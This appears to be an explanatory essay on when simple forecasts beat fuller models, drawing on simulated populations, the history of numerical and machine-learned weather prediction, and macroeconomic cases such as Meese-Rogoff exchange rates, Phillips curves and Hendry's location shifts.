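Suppose the population varies around its average with standard deviation σ. A forecaster who always predicts the average has a root mean squared error of σ. Another forecaster runs the true model once and reports where the run ends up. Far enough ahead, the shocks have separated the run from the real population, so the two are unrelated but vary equally widely. The squared error is then the sum of the two variances:

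error of one run = √(σ² + σ²) = 1.41σ

A single run of a perfect model therefore predicts 41% worse than the average does. It predicts peaks and troughs of the right size at the wrong times, and each mistimed peak adds to the error.

The forecaster can fix this by running the model many times, with different random shocks, and reporting the mean. The mean of m independent runs has variance σ²/m, so the error falls to σ√(1 + 1/m). With ten runs it is 1.05σ, and with more runs it approaches σ. At this horizon the true model can do no better than the average, because the starting conditions no longer help predict the population.

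At shorter horizons the runs still follow the population to some extent, with correlation c between a run and the real outcome. When the model is true, two runs also have correlation c with each other, and the error of the average of m runs is σ√((1 − c)(1 + 1/m)). The table gives errors as multiples of σ.

| Correlation between run and outcome | One run | Mean of ten runs | Always predicting the average |
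|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (short horizon) | 0.45 | **0.33** | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | **0.74** | 1 |
| 0 (long horizon) | 1.41 | 1.05 | **1** |

A single run predicts worse than the average as soon as the correlation drops below 0.5. At that point, the mean of ten runs still has an error about a quarter smaller than the average's. A researcher who scored only single runs would conclude much too early that the true model had stopped being useful.

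Squared error also doesn't measure how well a model captures the population's variability. Using the average as the forecast implies that the population never changes. An ecologist who wants to know how often it will fall below 0.3 can count how many runs of the true model do so, and this count is useful even at horizons where no single run is useful. *Position* (2026), which argues for using dynamical systems in forecasting, says that such long-term statistics may often matter more than the exact path. The true model would score better for capturing these statistics if a log score were applied to the whole spread of its runs.

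All of this assumes that the model is true. Frigg uses the logistic map in *Probabilistic forecasting* to argue that if a nonlinear model is even slightly wrong, treating its output as probabilities for making decisions can be seriously misleading. Averaging more runs reduces the scatter from random shocks, but it can't remove a mistake in the equations, because every run contains the same mistake.

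## Weather: fuller physics against simplified and learned models

Hartig and Dormann could start each forecast from the true population because they had simulated it. Weather forecasters have to measure the atmosphere first, and bad measurements can ruin a forecast well before chaos magnifies the errors. This happened to Lewis Fry Richardson, the English scientist who first tried to calculate the weather from the laws of physics. He worked by hand from the most complete observations he could find, and in 1922 he published his results for two points in central Europe. He calculated that surface pressure would rise by 145 hectopascals (hPa) in six hours, about a seventh of the air's total pressure. The barometer had been nearly steady, so a forecast of "no change" would have been almost exactly right.

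### Why Richardson's forecast failed

The meteorologist Peter Lynch rebuilt the calculation on a computer, keeping as close as he could to Richardson's method. He then ran it again after filtering the starting data. Lynch, in *From Richardson to early numerical weather prediction*, gives the six-hour pressure changes in hPa:

| Height | Richardson | Reconstruction | Reconstruction with filtered data |
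|---|---|---|---|
| 11.8 km | 48.3 | 48.5 | −0.2 |
| 7.2 km | 77.0 | 76.7 | −2.6 |
| 4.2 km | 103.2 | 102.1 | −3.0 |
| 2.0 km | 126.5 | 124.5 | −3.1 |
| Surface | 145.1 | 145.4 | −0.9 |

Surface pressure is the weight of the air overhead, so it rises when more air flows into a column than flows out. If the wind enters one side of a column 200 km wide at 10 metres per second and leaves the other at 8.7, the amount of air in the column grows by 14% in six hours. A surface pressure of 1,000 hPa would then rise by 140 hPa. An average wind error of 1.3 metres per second is therefore enough to produce a result like Richardson's.

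In the atmosphere, inflow at some heights nearly cancels outflow at others. Large-scale winds outside the tropics also blow almost along lines of equal pressure, because the push from high to low pressure nearly balances the deflection caused by the Earth's rotation. Meteorologists call a wind in exact balance geostrophic. Changes in surface pressure depend on small departures from that balance, and Richardson's observations were too rough to capture those departures.

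Richardson's starting winds and pressures were out of balance, and his equations correctly turned the mismatch into gravity waves, in which air piles up, flows back and piles up again. If such a wave swings the pressure 8 hPa above and below its average every two hours, the pressure climbs by 25 hPa an hour at its fastest. Extending that rate over six hours gives a forecast rise of 150 hPa. Lynch concludes that the unbalanced data caused Richardson's error and the six-hour extrapolation made it worse. Filtering the starting data removes the fast oscillations and leaves the slower changes that make up the weather.

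Richardson had reached much the same diagnosis. He called the forecast "a fairly correct deduction from a somewhat unnatural initial distribution" (quoted in Lynch 2007, *The origins of computer weather prediction and climate modeling*). He traced the error to the starting winds and suggested smoothing them. Later he wrote that a second edition of his book should drop the continuity equation, which expresses the conservation of mass. Max Margules had shown in 1904 that forecasting pressure directly from that equation was very error-prone, because large terms in it nearly cancel. But the equation was not at fault, since most current weather models use it with starting data adjusted for balance.

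A change of −0.9 hPa is believable, but a result from one place on one day doesn't prove that the forecast was skilful. Richardson's time step was also too long for a stable calculation, so repeating the procedure to forecast further ahead would have failed for a different reason.

The standard method in Richardson's day was to search an index of old weather maps for one that resembled the present map, much like state-space reconstruction. Richardson doubted that a catalogue of past weather would contain a close enough match, and Lynch agrees that the method had limited success. But it never produced a pressure rise of 145 hPa, because every forecast came from weather that had already occurred.

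### One layer or several

Jule Charney, who led the meteorologists on John von Neumann's computer project at Princeton, avoided Richardson's problem by making the equations less exact. His quasi-geostrophic equations assume that wind and pressure stay close to balance, which removes gravity waves. Phillips (1987) explains in *Development of a Scientific Basis for Weather Prediction* that forecasters no longer had to measure the small difference between the real wind and the geostrophic wind, so ordinary balloon data were good enough. Removing the fast waves also allowed longer time steps.

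The simplest model of this kind is barotropic, which means that it treats the atmosphere as a single layer. It has one rule, which applies to each parcel of air as it moves:

spin relative to the ground + spin from the Earth's rotation = constant

In the northern hemisphere, the Earth's contribution grows towards the north, so air that moves north must lose some of its own spin, which bends its path clockwise, back towards the south. As it moves south, it gains spin and bends north again. The rule produces the long meanders of the high-level winds, which strongly influence how storms develop and move.

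*Numerical Integration of the Barotropic Vorticity Equation* (Charney, Fjortoft and von Neumann, 1950) presented four 24-hour forecasts for the 500 hPa level, which is about 5.5 km up and has half the air's mass below it. Each forecast took the ENIAC, an early electronic computer, about 24 hours to calculate. The forecasts matched the large-scale flow reasonably well, although one underestimated a deepening storm over the United States. Phillips says nobody would now consider them very good, but they were good enough to start modern forecasting.

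Shuman's *Weather Prediction* (1979) names two serious disadvantages of a barotropic model: it forecasts only one level, and it can't generate storms. Most large storms outside the tropics get their energy from temperature contrasts. Cold air sinks beneath neighbouring warm air, and some of the stored energy becomes wind. A baroclinic model represents this process, usually with several layers. Both models are grade 3 because they use real physics in approximate form, but the baroclinic one includes more of the mechanism.

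The Princeton group had some evidence that the addition helped. Their two- and three-level models reproduced the severe storm of Thanksgiving Day 1950 reasonably well. Lynch calls this success "something of a fluke", and it was not a fair test because the group had tuned the models on that same storm.

### Back to one level

In 1954 the US Weather Bureau, Air Force and Navy founded the Joint Numerical Weather Prediction Unit, which began daily computer forecasts in May 1955 with Charney's three-level model. NOAA's *Our History* calls the results "very disappointing and not usable by forecasters". By 1958 the unit had returned to a one-level model, which Shuman (1977), in *Numerical Weather Prediction*, describes as the first skilful model in operation. According to Lynch, Shuman later wrote that the multi-level models had been consistently worse.

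Reports from the time are milder. Philip Thompson described the unit's first year in the Deutscher Wetterdienst's *Symposium über Numerische Wettervorhersage in Frankfurt a. M* (1957), the proceedings of a May 1956 meeting. Over five months, the one-level forecasts for 500 hPa were "slightly but not significantly better" than the three-level ones, and both were as good as human forecasters'. Near the ground, the three-level forecasts were slightly worse than the human ones. Thompson was presenting the unit's own work, so he had reason to be generous. But the accounts may also differ because they are about different things. A forecast can score well for the wind 5.5 km up and still be of little use for predicting tomorrow's weather on the ground.

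In the same Deutscher Wetterdienst volume, W. Lawrence Gates compares the barotropic model with a simple baroclinic one, the thermotropic model, on 60 forecasts for January 1953. At 500 hPa, the median correlation between the forecast and observed 24-hour changes was 0.80 for both models, so the added physics brought no improvement there. It did allow the thermotropic model to forecast changes near the ground, which the barotropic model could not do, and the median correlation for those forecasts was 0.69.

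Thompson's group also inspected more than five hundred forecasts for systematic errors. The layered models created false areas of high pressure in the lowest air, probably because parts of their equations used fixed standard values for the air's spin and its resistance to vertical movement, which vary from place to place. Runs with and without this simplification partly confirmed this. The geostrophic approximation caused other false highs at every level. Storms formed too weakly east of the Rocky Mountains because the models ignored the terrain, and the coarse grids made medium-sized features move too slowly.

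Errors also spread inwards from the edges of the map, where the computer had no information about approaching weather. They could spoil an area half the size of the United States within 36 hours, and they probably degraded the three-level model's forecasts more, because its map was smaller. In the routine Thompson described in 1956, that model ran on 19 by 29 points about 275 km apart. The one-level model ran on 20 by 23 points about 550 km apart, which covered more than three times the area. Its small advantage might have come from this larger map rather than its simpler physics. The thermotropic model, which also had a large map and included major terrain, had clearly beaten the human forecasters at 500 hPa since April 1956. So the unit's own figures do not show that leaving out temperature contrasts improved the forecasts.

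Computing power forced a choice between a larger map, a finer grid and more layers. In a stable calculation, nothing may cross more than about one grid interval in a single time step:

time step ≤ grid spacing / fastest signal speed

Shuman calculates the computing time for an early one-level model of the northern hemisphere. Its smallest grid interval was 150 km and its fastest signals moved at up to 240 metres per second, which limited each time step to 625 seconds, so the model used ten-minute steps. A day's forecast took 144 steps at 4,000 points, with about 100 instructions per point at each step, or roughly 60 million instructions in all. This took 45 to 60 minutes on the unit's first computer, an IBM 701. Halving the grid spacing would have required four times as many points and twice as many steps, increasing the calculation to six to eight hours. Extra layers would have multiplied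 the work again.

The one-level model of 1958 was also much better built than the models of 1955. NOAA lists improved numerical methods, automatic analysis of the starting observations and a map of the northern hemisphere, and the unit also had a faster computer. Wiin-Nielsen (1991), in *The birth of numerical weather prediction*, identifies the very long waves in the flow and inconsistencies in the geostrophic approximation as two major obstacles in the first experimental forecasts. Modellers corrected the long waves partly by using a false value for the depth of the layer. In the version of the barotropic equations that Shuman sets out, they divide the depth by about four so that the waves behave more like those in the real atmosphere.

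### When the fuller models overtook

A three-layer model returned to operation in 1962, according to *The IBM 7090 Era in Numerical Weather Prediction (1959–1969)*, an online history. In June 1966, the National Meteorological Center, which had taken over the US forecasts, made a larger change by introducing a six-level model based on the primitive equations. These are close to the equations Richardson used, and they allow gravity waves. Lynch reports that the S1 score for one-day forecasts at 500 hPa immediately fell by about five points.

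The S1 score measures errors in the slope of the pressure field, which largely determines the wind. A score of 20 is virtually perfect and 70 is worthless, so Shuman converts it to a percentage:

skill = 2 × (70 − S1)

So five points equal ten percentage points of skill. In the first twenty years of computer forecasting, the skill of 36-hour forecasts rose from about 30% to about 60%.

By 1966 forecasters had the computing power, data and methods that the fuller equations required. The new computer was about a hundred times faster than the IBM 701. Regular balloon soundings now measured the air at many heights, and meteorologists had learned to adjust the starting data so that winds and pressures were in balance. Because the new model arrived with a new computer, we can't credit all five points to better physics. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that simple models forecast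 the weather better in principle.

More detail also improved forecasts once computers could handle it. Shuman compares 48-hour forecasts of a storm that crossed the eastern United States at Christmas 1975. A model with a 335 km grid missed the important events, while one with a 60 km grid put the storm's centre in exactly the right place. This was a selected case, though he reports similar results for several others. Even the finest model had trouble over the Gulf states, probably because they lay near the edge of the area it covered.

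British forecasters judged one-level models inadequate and never used them, so they had no operational model until the end of 1965. In 1972 they introduced a ten-level model with a much fuller treatment of physical processes, which gave them their first useful rain forecasts. In the United States, Shuman found that forecasts of rainfall amounts had improved sharply around 1960 and then hardly at all for fifteen years, even though wind forecasts kept improving.

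### Learned models

The newest alternatives to physical models are neural networks trained on decades of past weather. Most don't have the laws of motion built in, so they count as crude models here, although they can have tens of millions of fitted parameters. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, takes the state of the global atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and repeats this to reach ten days. Its developers compared it with the main single forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, then widely regarded as the best physical forecast, and found GraphCast more accurate on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and forecast horizon.

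Part of that advantage came from how the forecasts were scored. The developers trained GraphCast to minimize squared error, which teaches a network to smooth out details whose timing it can't predict. The European forecast was a single run, with sharp storms that could be in the wrong place. Blurring a forecast lowers its squared error, much as averaging many runs did for the simulated populations.

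Smoothing can't explain the results of GenCast, a later DeepMind model that produces many separate forecasts. In 2024 DeepMind compared it with the European Centre's full set of 50 varied physical runs, using scores for probability forecasts, and GenCast did better in 97% of 1,320 comparisons. In February 2025 the European Centre began running its own learned model, the AIFS, alongside its physical one, and reported gains of up to 20% on some measures, including tropical cyclone tracks.

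These learned models replace physics in the step that carries the weather forward, but they still depend on physical models for their training data and starting points. They were trained mainly on ERA5, a record that the European Centre made by running a physical model through past decades and repeatedly correcting it with observations. Physical models also help prepare the starting data for their forecasts by turning scattered measurements into a complete map in which winds and pressures are consistent, something Richardson lacked.

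### Where physics kept an edge

Learned models have the least data to draw on when they forecast weather unlike any in their training data. In 2025 Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues tested three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, on heat, cold and wind that broke the local records in those data. The European Centre's physical model had smaller errors at nearly all forecast horizons. The learned models predicted too few records. Their forecasts were too cool for hot extremes and too warm for cold ones, and these errors grew with the margin by which the old record was broken. Good average scores can hide this weakness because record-breaking weather makes up only a small part of the test data.

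Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran a more controlled test the same year. They trained one version of a learned model, FourCastNet, on all the weather from 1979 to 2015, and another on the same data without any tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5. Both versions were about equally accurate for global weather. But the version trained without strong cyclones could not accurately forecast category 5 storms, so it had not learned from weak storms how far a cyclone can intensify. When the researchers removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill there, so it could apply patterns it had learned in one ocean to another, which a table of local frequencies could not do.

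Both studies used models first released in 2022 or 2023, so they don't establish a permanent limit on learned forecasting. The cyclone study also didn't test how well a physical model would have forecast the same storms. But the researchers knew exactly what they had removed, and could trace the failure to the missing storms.

In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig made very small changes to the starting data of Pangu-Weather, a learned model, and measured how quickly the resulting forecasts separated. In physical models, such differences grow very fast at first, which limits how far ahead anyone could forecast even with nearly perfect measurements. Pangu-Weather did not reproduce this fast growth, and taken at face value, its behaviour implied that the weather has no such limit. When Selz and Craig made the changes as large as today's measurement errors, Pangu-Weather behaved much like the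 physical models. Ordinary forecast scores would not show the difference, because every real forecast starts with errors of that larger size.

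## Macroeconomics: forecasts after the economy has changed

The laws of physics did not change between Richardson's forecast and the six-level model of 1966, so meteorologists could keep nearly the same equations while they improved the data and the computers. Economists can't rely on such stability, because governments abandon exchange-rate systems and central banks adopt new goals. An equation that has described inflation well for twenty years can be wrong about the next two. Crude forecasts have beaten forecasts based on economic theory in many comparisons, and three of those results became famous.

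### A large model against small equations

In the late 1960s, the Federal Reserve Board and economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Pennsylvania developed a large model of the US economy. Its equations traced, for example, how interest rates affect investment and how investment affects employment. *The Prediction Performance of the FRB-MIT-PENN Model of the U.S. Economy* (Nelson, 1972) compared it with simple time-series equations, which predict each variable only from its own past values and past errors. The large model fitted the past more closely, but the simple equations predicted later quarters better. Results like this helped make such equations popular in the 1970s.

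Large models did better in a later test. In 1990 Ray Fair and Robert Shiller compared pairs of forecasts of US output growth to see whether each contained information that the other lacked. Fair's own model, also a system of economic relationships, did very well against a variety of rivals. This doesn't contradict Nelson, because a forecast can have larger errors than its rival and still contain information the rival lacks. The large models of the period belong in grade 4, since economists disagreed about the behaviour the models' equations described and about whether it would stay the same when policy changed.

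### Exchange-rate theories against "no change"

In 1973 the major currencies began to float, so markets rather than governments set their prices. Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, tested three theories of how those prices move. In all three, a currency loses value when its supply grows faster than the supply of other currencies, and incomes and interest rates also matter. One theory assumes that the prices of goods adjust at once, another assumes that they adjust slowly, and the third also includes trade balances. Meese and Rogoff fitted the models to monthly data from March 1973 and began forecasting in November 1976, up to twelve months ahead. They then repeatedly added a month of data, refitted the models and forecast again, until June 1981.

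Meese and Rogoff found that exchange-rate models predicted no better than a forecast of "no change", even when given the actual future values of their inputs, such as next year's money supplies and interest rates. Nobody should expect to forecast exchange rates well, because traders who could foresee a rise would buy until it had already happened. But this can't fully explain the result, since the models only had to predict how the exchange rate would respond to those inputs.

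The table shows root mean squared errors, roughly in per cent, for forecasts twelve months ahead. It comes from a variant that uses price levels in place of money supplies. Meese and Rogoff tried this variant because the usual money demand equations had broken down.

| Exchange rate | No change | Prices adjust at once | Prices adjust slowly | Slow prices and trade balances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
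| Dollar/mark | **12.98** | 15.25 | 16.89 | 17.52 |
| Dollar/yen | **18.31** | 21.80 | 20.55 | 20.65 |
| Dollar/pound | **9.96** | 12.51 | 12.28 | 14.77 |
| Dollar against a basket of currencies | **8.65** | 10.48 | 9.52 | 9.45 |

Including the one-month and six-month forecasts, the theories in this variant had larger errors than "no change" in 35 of 36 comparisons and tied in the other. A few other variants beat "no change", but never consistently across currencies and horizons. "No change" was not a good forecast either, with a typical error of 18% for the yen. Statistical methods without economic theory also generally failed to beat it.

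Estimation error was an obvious possible explanation, because the first forecasts were based on less than four years of data. In a companion study, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983), the same economists took most of the coefficients from theory and earlier research instead of fitting them. The models still predicted worse than the crude forecast at horizons under a year, though they occasionally did better at longer ones. This suggests that the mechanism was wrong, and there was independent evidence that it was. The first theory assumes that goods cost the same in every country once their prices are converted into one currency, which was plainly untrue over short periods in the 1970s. These theories are therefore grade 4, and their failure is little evidence of how a correct model would have done.

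When the two economists later examined forecasts from November 1980 to June 1984, the theories sometimes had smaller errors than "no change", but the difference came close to statistical significance only for the yen. *Demystifying the Meese–Rogoff Puzzle* argues that the original result holds only for scores that depend on the size of the error. Suppose a currency rises by 2% and a model predicted a rise of 5%. The model's error is 3 points and that of "no change" is 2, but only a trader following the model would have bought the currency. The objection is fair and limits what the original test proved, but a theory that gets the direction right and the size badly wrong still isn't an accurate description.

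### The Phillips curve against last year's inflation

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips reported that British wages had risen faster when unemployment was low. The modern Phillips curve relates unemployment to changes in inflation, on the assumption that inflation holds steady at a certain level of unemployment, the NAIRU (non-accelerating inflation rate of unemployment). If unemployment falls below that level, employers compete for scarce workers, and inflation rises.

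Atkeson and Ohanian (2001), in *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?*, used US data from 1984 to 1999 to compare three versions of the Phillips curve with a naive forecast that inflation over the next year will equal inflation over the last. Clement (2001) reports the results in *The Magic's Gone*. The naive forecast was 88% more accurate than a textbook curve and at least 4% more accurate than a version based on an index of 85 economic indicators. It did about as well as a version that used several past values of unemployment and inflation. Federal Reserve staff forecasts, which drew partly on such curves, had errors 1% larger than the naive forecast's between 1984 and 1996. The Phillips curves were also no better than a coin flip at predicting whether inflation would rise or fall.

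The relationship had been much stronger in data from 1960 to 1983. Inflation held steady when unemployment was about 6%, and unemployment of 4% implied that inflation would rise by one percentage point over the following year. In the later data, the same unemployment rate implied a rise of only a quarter of a point.

Stock and Watson (2008), in *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts*, checked the result with 192 forecasting procedures, five measures of inflation and data from 1953 to 2008. They found that it is sensitive to the period and the forecast horizon. Phillips curves did worse than forecasts from past inflation alone in the mid-1990s but better in the late 1990s. On average since 1985, they did not beat a good forecast from past inflation. NBER's *Inflation Forecasting* adds that models using asset prices or the money supply appear to be even less stable. Stock and Watson also doubt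 that forecasters should take the averages literally. They suspect that a forecaster who was told that unemployment was about to jump by two percentage points would lower the inflation forecast despite these results.

Estimation error explains part of the weakness. Bargman, Medda and Sharma (2026), in *Latent Variable Phillips Curve*, combine the usual predictors into a single measure of price pressure, giving every predictor the same pattern of delays. With three predictors and eight quarters of delay, this reduces the number of coefficients from 25 to 12. They tried 3,968 random combinations of predictors on US inflation from 1983 to 2025, and the smaller models reliably beat ordinary Phillips curves six to eight quarters ahead. These models were only slightly better than forecasts from past inflation alone.

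Atkeson and Ohanian concluded that economists should stop looking for a Phillips curve that forecasts well. Others think the curve has the wrong shape. In *It's Baaack*, Eggertsson and Benigno (2024) note that before the inflation of 2021 most economists thought the curve was very flat, and that professional forecasters and the Federal Reserve missed the surge. They argue for a curve that bends, so that inflation responds strongly when workers are scarce. A forecast that repeated the previous year's inflation would have missed the surge too, since inflation in 2020 was low. The idea that scarce labour pushes up wages and prices has wide support, which would make the Phillips curve grade 3. Economists who think the link has disappeared would put it in grade 4.

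### What a shift does to a true model

None of these cases involved a model that everyone accepted as correct. In the 1990s Michael Clements and David Hendry showed that even a correct model could forecast worse than a crude one if the economy changed after the model was fitted. Location shifts, such as a lasting rise in average inflation, matter most.

Let y be a country's inflation rate, which returns halfway to its mean m each quarter:

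next y = m + 0.5 × (y − m) + noise

The noise has variance 1, and y has variance 1/(1 − 0.25), or 1.33, so its standard deviation is 1.15. Suppose the mean is 2% and inflation is now 4%. The true model forecasts 3%. Its only error is the noise, so its mean squared error is 1. The "no change" rule forecasts 4%. Leaving out the return towards the mean adds an average of 0.25 × 1.33 to its squared error, which brings its mean squared error to 1.33.

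Now suppose the mean moves from 2% to 6% and nobody revises the model. Once inflation has settled near 6%, the model still uses 2% as the mean, so it forecasts a fall to 4%. Inflation instead stays near 6%, and the same 2-point error recurs every quarter, which raises the model's squared error to 2² + 1 = 5. The "no change" forecast doesn't use the mean, so its squared error is still 1.33.

For a shift of size d, the unrevised model's squared error is 1 + (d/2)². This exceeds 1.33 when d is more than 1.15, which is one standard deviation of y. The same threshold applies at every horizon and for any speed of return. If a fraction ρ of any gap remains after each quarter, then h quarters ahead the two forecasts have these errors on top of the unavoidable noise:

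unrevised model: d² × (1 − ρ^h)²

no change: (variance of y) × (1 − ρ^h)²

The last factor is the same in both, so only the size of the shift matters. If the noise is normally distributed, inflation is at least one standard deviation from its mean about a third of the time even without a shift, so forecasters could easily overlook a shift that small at first.

The "no change" forecast is more accurate than the model only after the shift. In the quarter when the mean moves, its error is 5.33, slightly larger than the model's 5. Its error then falls to 2.33 in the next quarter and 1.58 in the one after.

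### The assumptions behind the result

Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, proves that a crude forecast can beat a model that was exactly right until the economy shifted. The proof covers several variables that grow over time and keep to long-run relationships with one another. It assumes that the model is linear, that its parameters have negligible estimation error, and that the data are accurate. The shift comes just before the forecast, and the forecaster has not allowed for it. The crude forecast is that each variable will change next quarter by as much as it did in the last. The model's forecasts are then wrong on average, while the crude forecasts are right on average, provided that the new growth rates are consistent with the long-run relationships. But the crude forecasts are noisier, so they have the smaller squared error only if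 the shift is large enough.

In the inflation example, last quarter's value helps to determine the next one, but a crude forecast can do better even without using a cause of what it predicts. Hendry (2008), in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, imagines an economy where national output depends only on the previous exchange rate, then abruptly starts to depend only on the previous interest rate. A forecaster who fits an equation with both causes to the whole record will still give weight to the exchange rate, which no longer matters but may swing widely. Forecasting that output will stay at its last value is less biased than using the equation, even though past output never affects output in this economy and the equation includes the right cause.

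If the forecaster knew the new mean, the true model would again forecast better, with an error of 1. Under the grades used here, the model was grade 1 until the shift. Afterwards its equations are still true but its mean is outdated, so it is no longer the correct model. But it's the best model anyone could have built from the old data, and nothing in those data could have shown that it would fail. According to Castle and Hendry's *Seeing into the Future* (2019), good and poor models can both forecast well or badly when unexpected shifts occur, so forecasting success has no necessary link to a model's closeness to the truth.

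It is harder to establish how often real forecasts fail for this reason. Hendry infers that shifts are common partly from how often forecasts fail, so those failures can't also count as evidence for his explanation of them. He also describes a test of the Norwegian central bank's model, which is better evidence. In forecasts covering all twelve quarters, the bank's model did well when given the actual future values of its inputs, and a method that extrapolated the latest change did worst. The researchers then split the same twelve quarters into three periods of four and made new forecasts at the start of each, so more of the forecasts began after a shift. The extrapolating method then came first more often than any other.

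The Phillips curve may also have undergone a location shift. In the data before 1984, the NAIRU was about 6%, and unemployment of 5% implied that inflation would rise by 0.6 points in a year. If the true NAIRU later fell to 5%, the old curve would have kept predicting that rise every year unemployment stayed at 5%, while inflation held steady. The *FRBSF Economic Letter* (2002), from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, lists demographic changes that affect the NAIRU among the possible reasons for the curve's instability. But the curve also became flatter, which is a change in slope rather than a location shift.

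### Intercept correction

Forecasters can repair a model after a shift without knowing what caused it. The usual method is intercept correction, which adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. If the model predicted 4% inflation last quarter and the actual rate was 6%, the forecaster adds 2 points to the next forecast. Hendry shows that the error of the corrected forecast equals the model's new error minus its previous one. A constant error therefore cancels out, but the corrected forecast's error includes noise from two quarters instead of one.

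| Mean squared error in the example | Unrevised model | No change | Model plus its latest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | **1** | 1.33 | 2 |
| Quarter of the shift | **5** | 5.33 | 6 |
| One quarter later | 5 | 2.33 | **2** |
| Two quarters later | 5 | **1.58** | 2 |
| After y has settled | 5 | **1.33** | 2 |

The correction doubles the error when nothing has shifted. Adding the average of several recent errors instead raises it less. With the last four errors, all from after the shift, the squared error is 1.25, which beats "no change", but the forecaster has to wait a year for those four errors. Averaging the forecasts of the unrevised model and "no change" gives a squared error of 1.08 before the shift and 2.08 after y has settled. This is never the best choice in the example, but it avoids the worst outcome after a shift and adds little error when there is none. Castle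 and Hendry report simulations in which an average of an economic model, a device that adapts to shifts and a simple time-series equation often came close to the best result.

Meese and Rogoff's models included a similar correction, since their main fitting method carried part of the last error forward. The exchange-rate theories made systematic errors and predicted much worse without this correction. Adding it removed most of the systematic error, but the theories still predicted worse than a forecast of "no change". The corrected model in the table shows the same pattern once y has settled, so a location shift could have contributed to the theories' poor results. It can't be the whole explanation, given the other evidence against them.

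### The best forecaster may be useless for policy

An intercept correction improves a forecast without changing the causal effects the model implies. A model that overstates the effect of a tax cut on spending will overstate it just as much after the correction. Hendry and Mizon (2001), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Structural Breaks and Policy Regime Shifts*, argue that economists should therefore not choose a model for policy by its forecasting record.

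A finance minister might read the best available forecast, dislike it and announce a major change of policy. If the forecast came from "no change", the forecaster has no reason within the method to revise it, because "no change" doesn't include interest rates or taxes and so implies that changing them has no effect. By contrast, a model of the tax and benefit system might accurately calculate how a new tax rate would alter government revenue, yet still forecast revenue badly because it can't foresee a recession.

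Hendry and Mizon propose adding the economic model's estimate of a new policy's effect to the robust forecast. Suppose a policy will raise y by 3 next quarter. "No change" alone has a squared error of 1.33 + 3², or 10.33. If the economic model's estimate is 2, adding it reduces the error to 2.33. The estimate helps as long as it has the right sign and is less than twice the true effect, because it is then closer to the true effect than zero is. A model that forecasts badly can easily meet that condition, but its forecasting record doesn't show whether it does, so economists need other evidence about the effects of policy.

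### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas gave a different reason to distrust the large models. People base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do, so when policy changes, their behaviour changes, and the equations that economists fitted to the old behaviour no longer hold. For example, a government might see that unemployment has been low when inflation was high, and decide to accept more inflation in return for more jobs. Once workers expect the higher inflation, they ask for higher wages to match it, and the extra jobs disappear. Many economists took the high inflation and high unemployment of the 1970s as confirmation of Lucas's argument.

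Hendry accepts that models break down but doubts that Lucas's mechanism explains most forecast failures. He argues mainly that a change in how people respond hardly affects forecasts if the averages stay the same. In the inflation example, suppose the mean stays at 2% but inflation starts to return to it fully within one quarter instead of halfway. The unrevised model's squared error rises only from 1 to 1.25, still below that of the "no change" forecast, which rises to 2.

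Such changes are also hard to detect. Hendry simulated a small economy with two variables, each of which depended on the previous values of both. He reversed the sign of three of the four coefficients halfway through the 120 observations. Standard tests detected the change in fewer than a quarter of the 1,000 simulations. He adds that people who can't foresee shifts may sensibly use rules such as "expect what happened last time", and these rules needn't change when policy does.

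This is a good argument against treating forecast failures as proof of the Lucas critique, but a weaker one against the critique itself. When Hendry fitted a model across the break in his simulated economy, the effects it implied sometimes had the wrong sign, and he acknowledges that undetected changes of this kind could be hazardous for policy. Lucas was concerned with policy advice, so his critique could be correct and important even if it rarely showed up in forecast errors.

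The two kinds of change are also hard to separate. If an equation has a fixed intercept, a change in its slope usually moves the mean, so a change in behaviour can cause a location shift. *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics* (Hendry 2017) finds that most of the sudden shifts it detects in British economic growth since the war coincided with major changes in economic policy. This fits Hendry's view if the policies moved average growth directly, and Lucas's if they moved it by changing how people behaved. The flattening of the Phillips curve plausibly fits Lucas's view, since another explanation in the *FRBSF Economic Letter* is a new monetary policy that changes what people expect.

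### DSGE models and vector autoregressions

Many economists responded to Lucas by building dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which start from assumptions about what households and firms want and what they can produce. A change of policy should not alter either. In these models, households typically plan their spending and work far into the future, firms set prices to maximize profit, and random shocks affect both. DSGE models are usually compared with vector autoregressions, which predict each of several variables from the recent values of all of them. Vector autoregressions contain little or no economic theory, so they count as crude models here.

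Neither structural models nor simple statistical ones consistently forecast better. Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters published a DSGE model in 2007 that became a standard for central banks. On US data from 1992 to 2007, simple autoregressions, which use only a variable's own past, typically forecast output growth better than the DSGE model at short horizons and worse at long ones. For inflation, the DSGE model did better at short horizons and the autoregressions did better at long ones. Small vector autoregressions sometimes beat the large ones that economists had used as the benchmark for DSGE models, so some of the earlier results in favor of DSGE models came from comparisons with a weak benchmark.

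In a broader comparison summarized by Bargman and colleagues, Jon Faust and Jonathan Wright tested 17 types of inflation forecast in 2013, including DSGE models. Only the judgements of human forecasters, from surveys and the Federal Reserve's staff, reliably beat a forecast from past inflation alone. Over the first year, even the survey forecasts reduced root mean squared error by less than 20% relative to the naive forecast. People can react to news of a shift before it appears in the data, which may be part of their advantage.

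DSGE models and vector autoregressions normally contain fixed long-run averages and forecast a return to them, even after a location shift has made those averages out of date. The Bank of England's DSGE model failed in the financial crisis of 2008, and the Bank replaced it with another, COMPASS. Bank economists later worked out that COMPASS would have predicted rising growth during the crisis, while output was falling sharply. Hendry shows that a simple autoregression made the same kind of mistake for the United States, so the theory in COMPASS was not the only possible cause.

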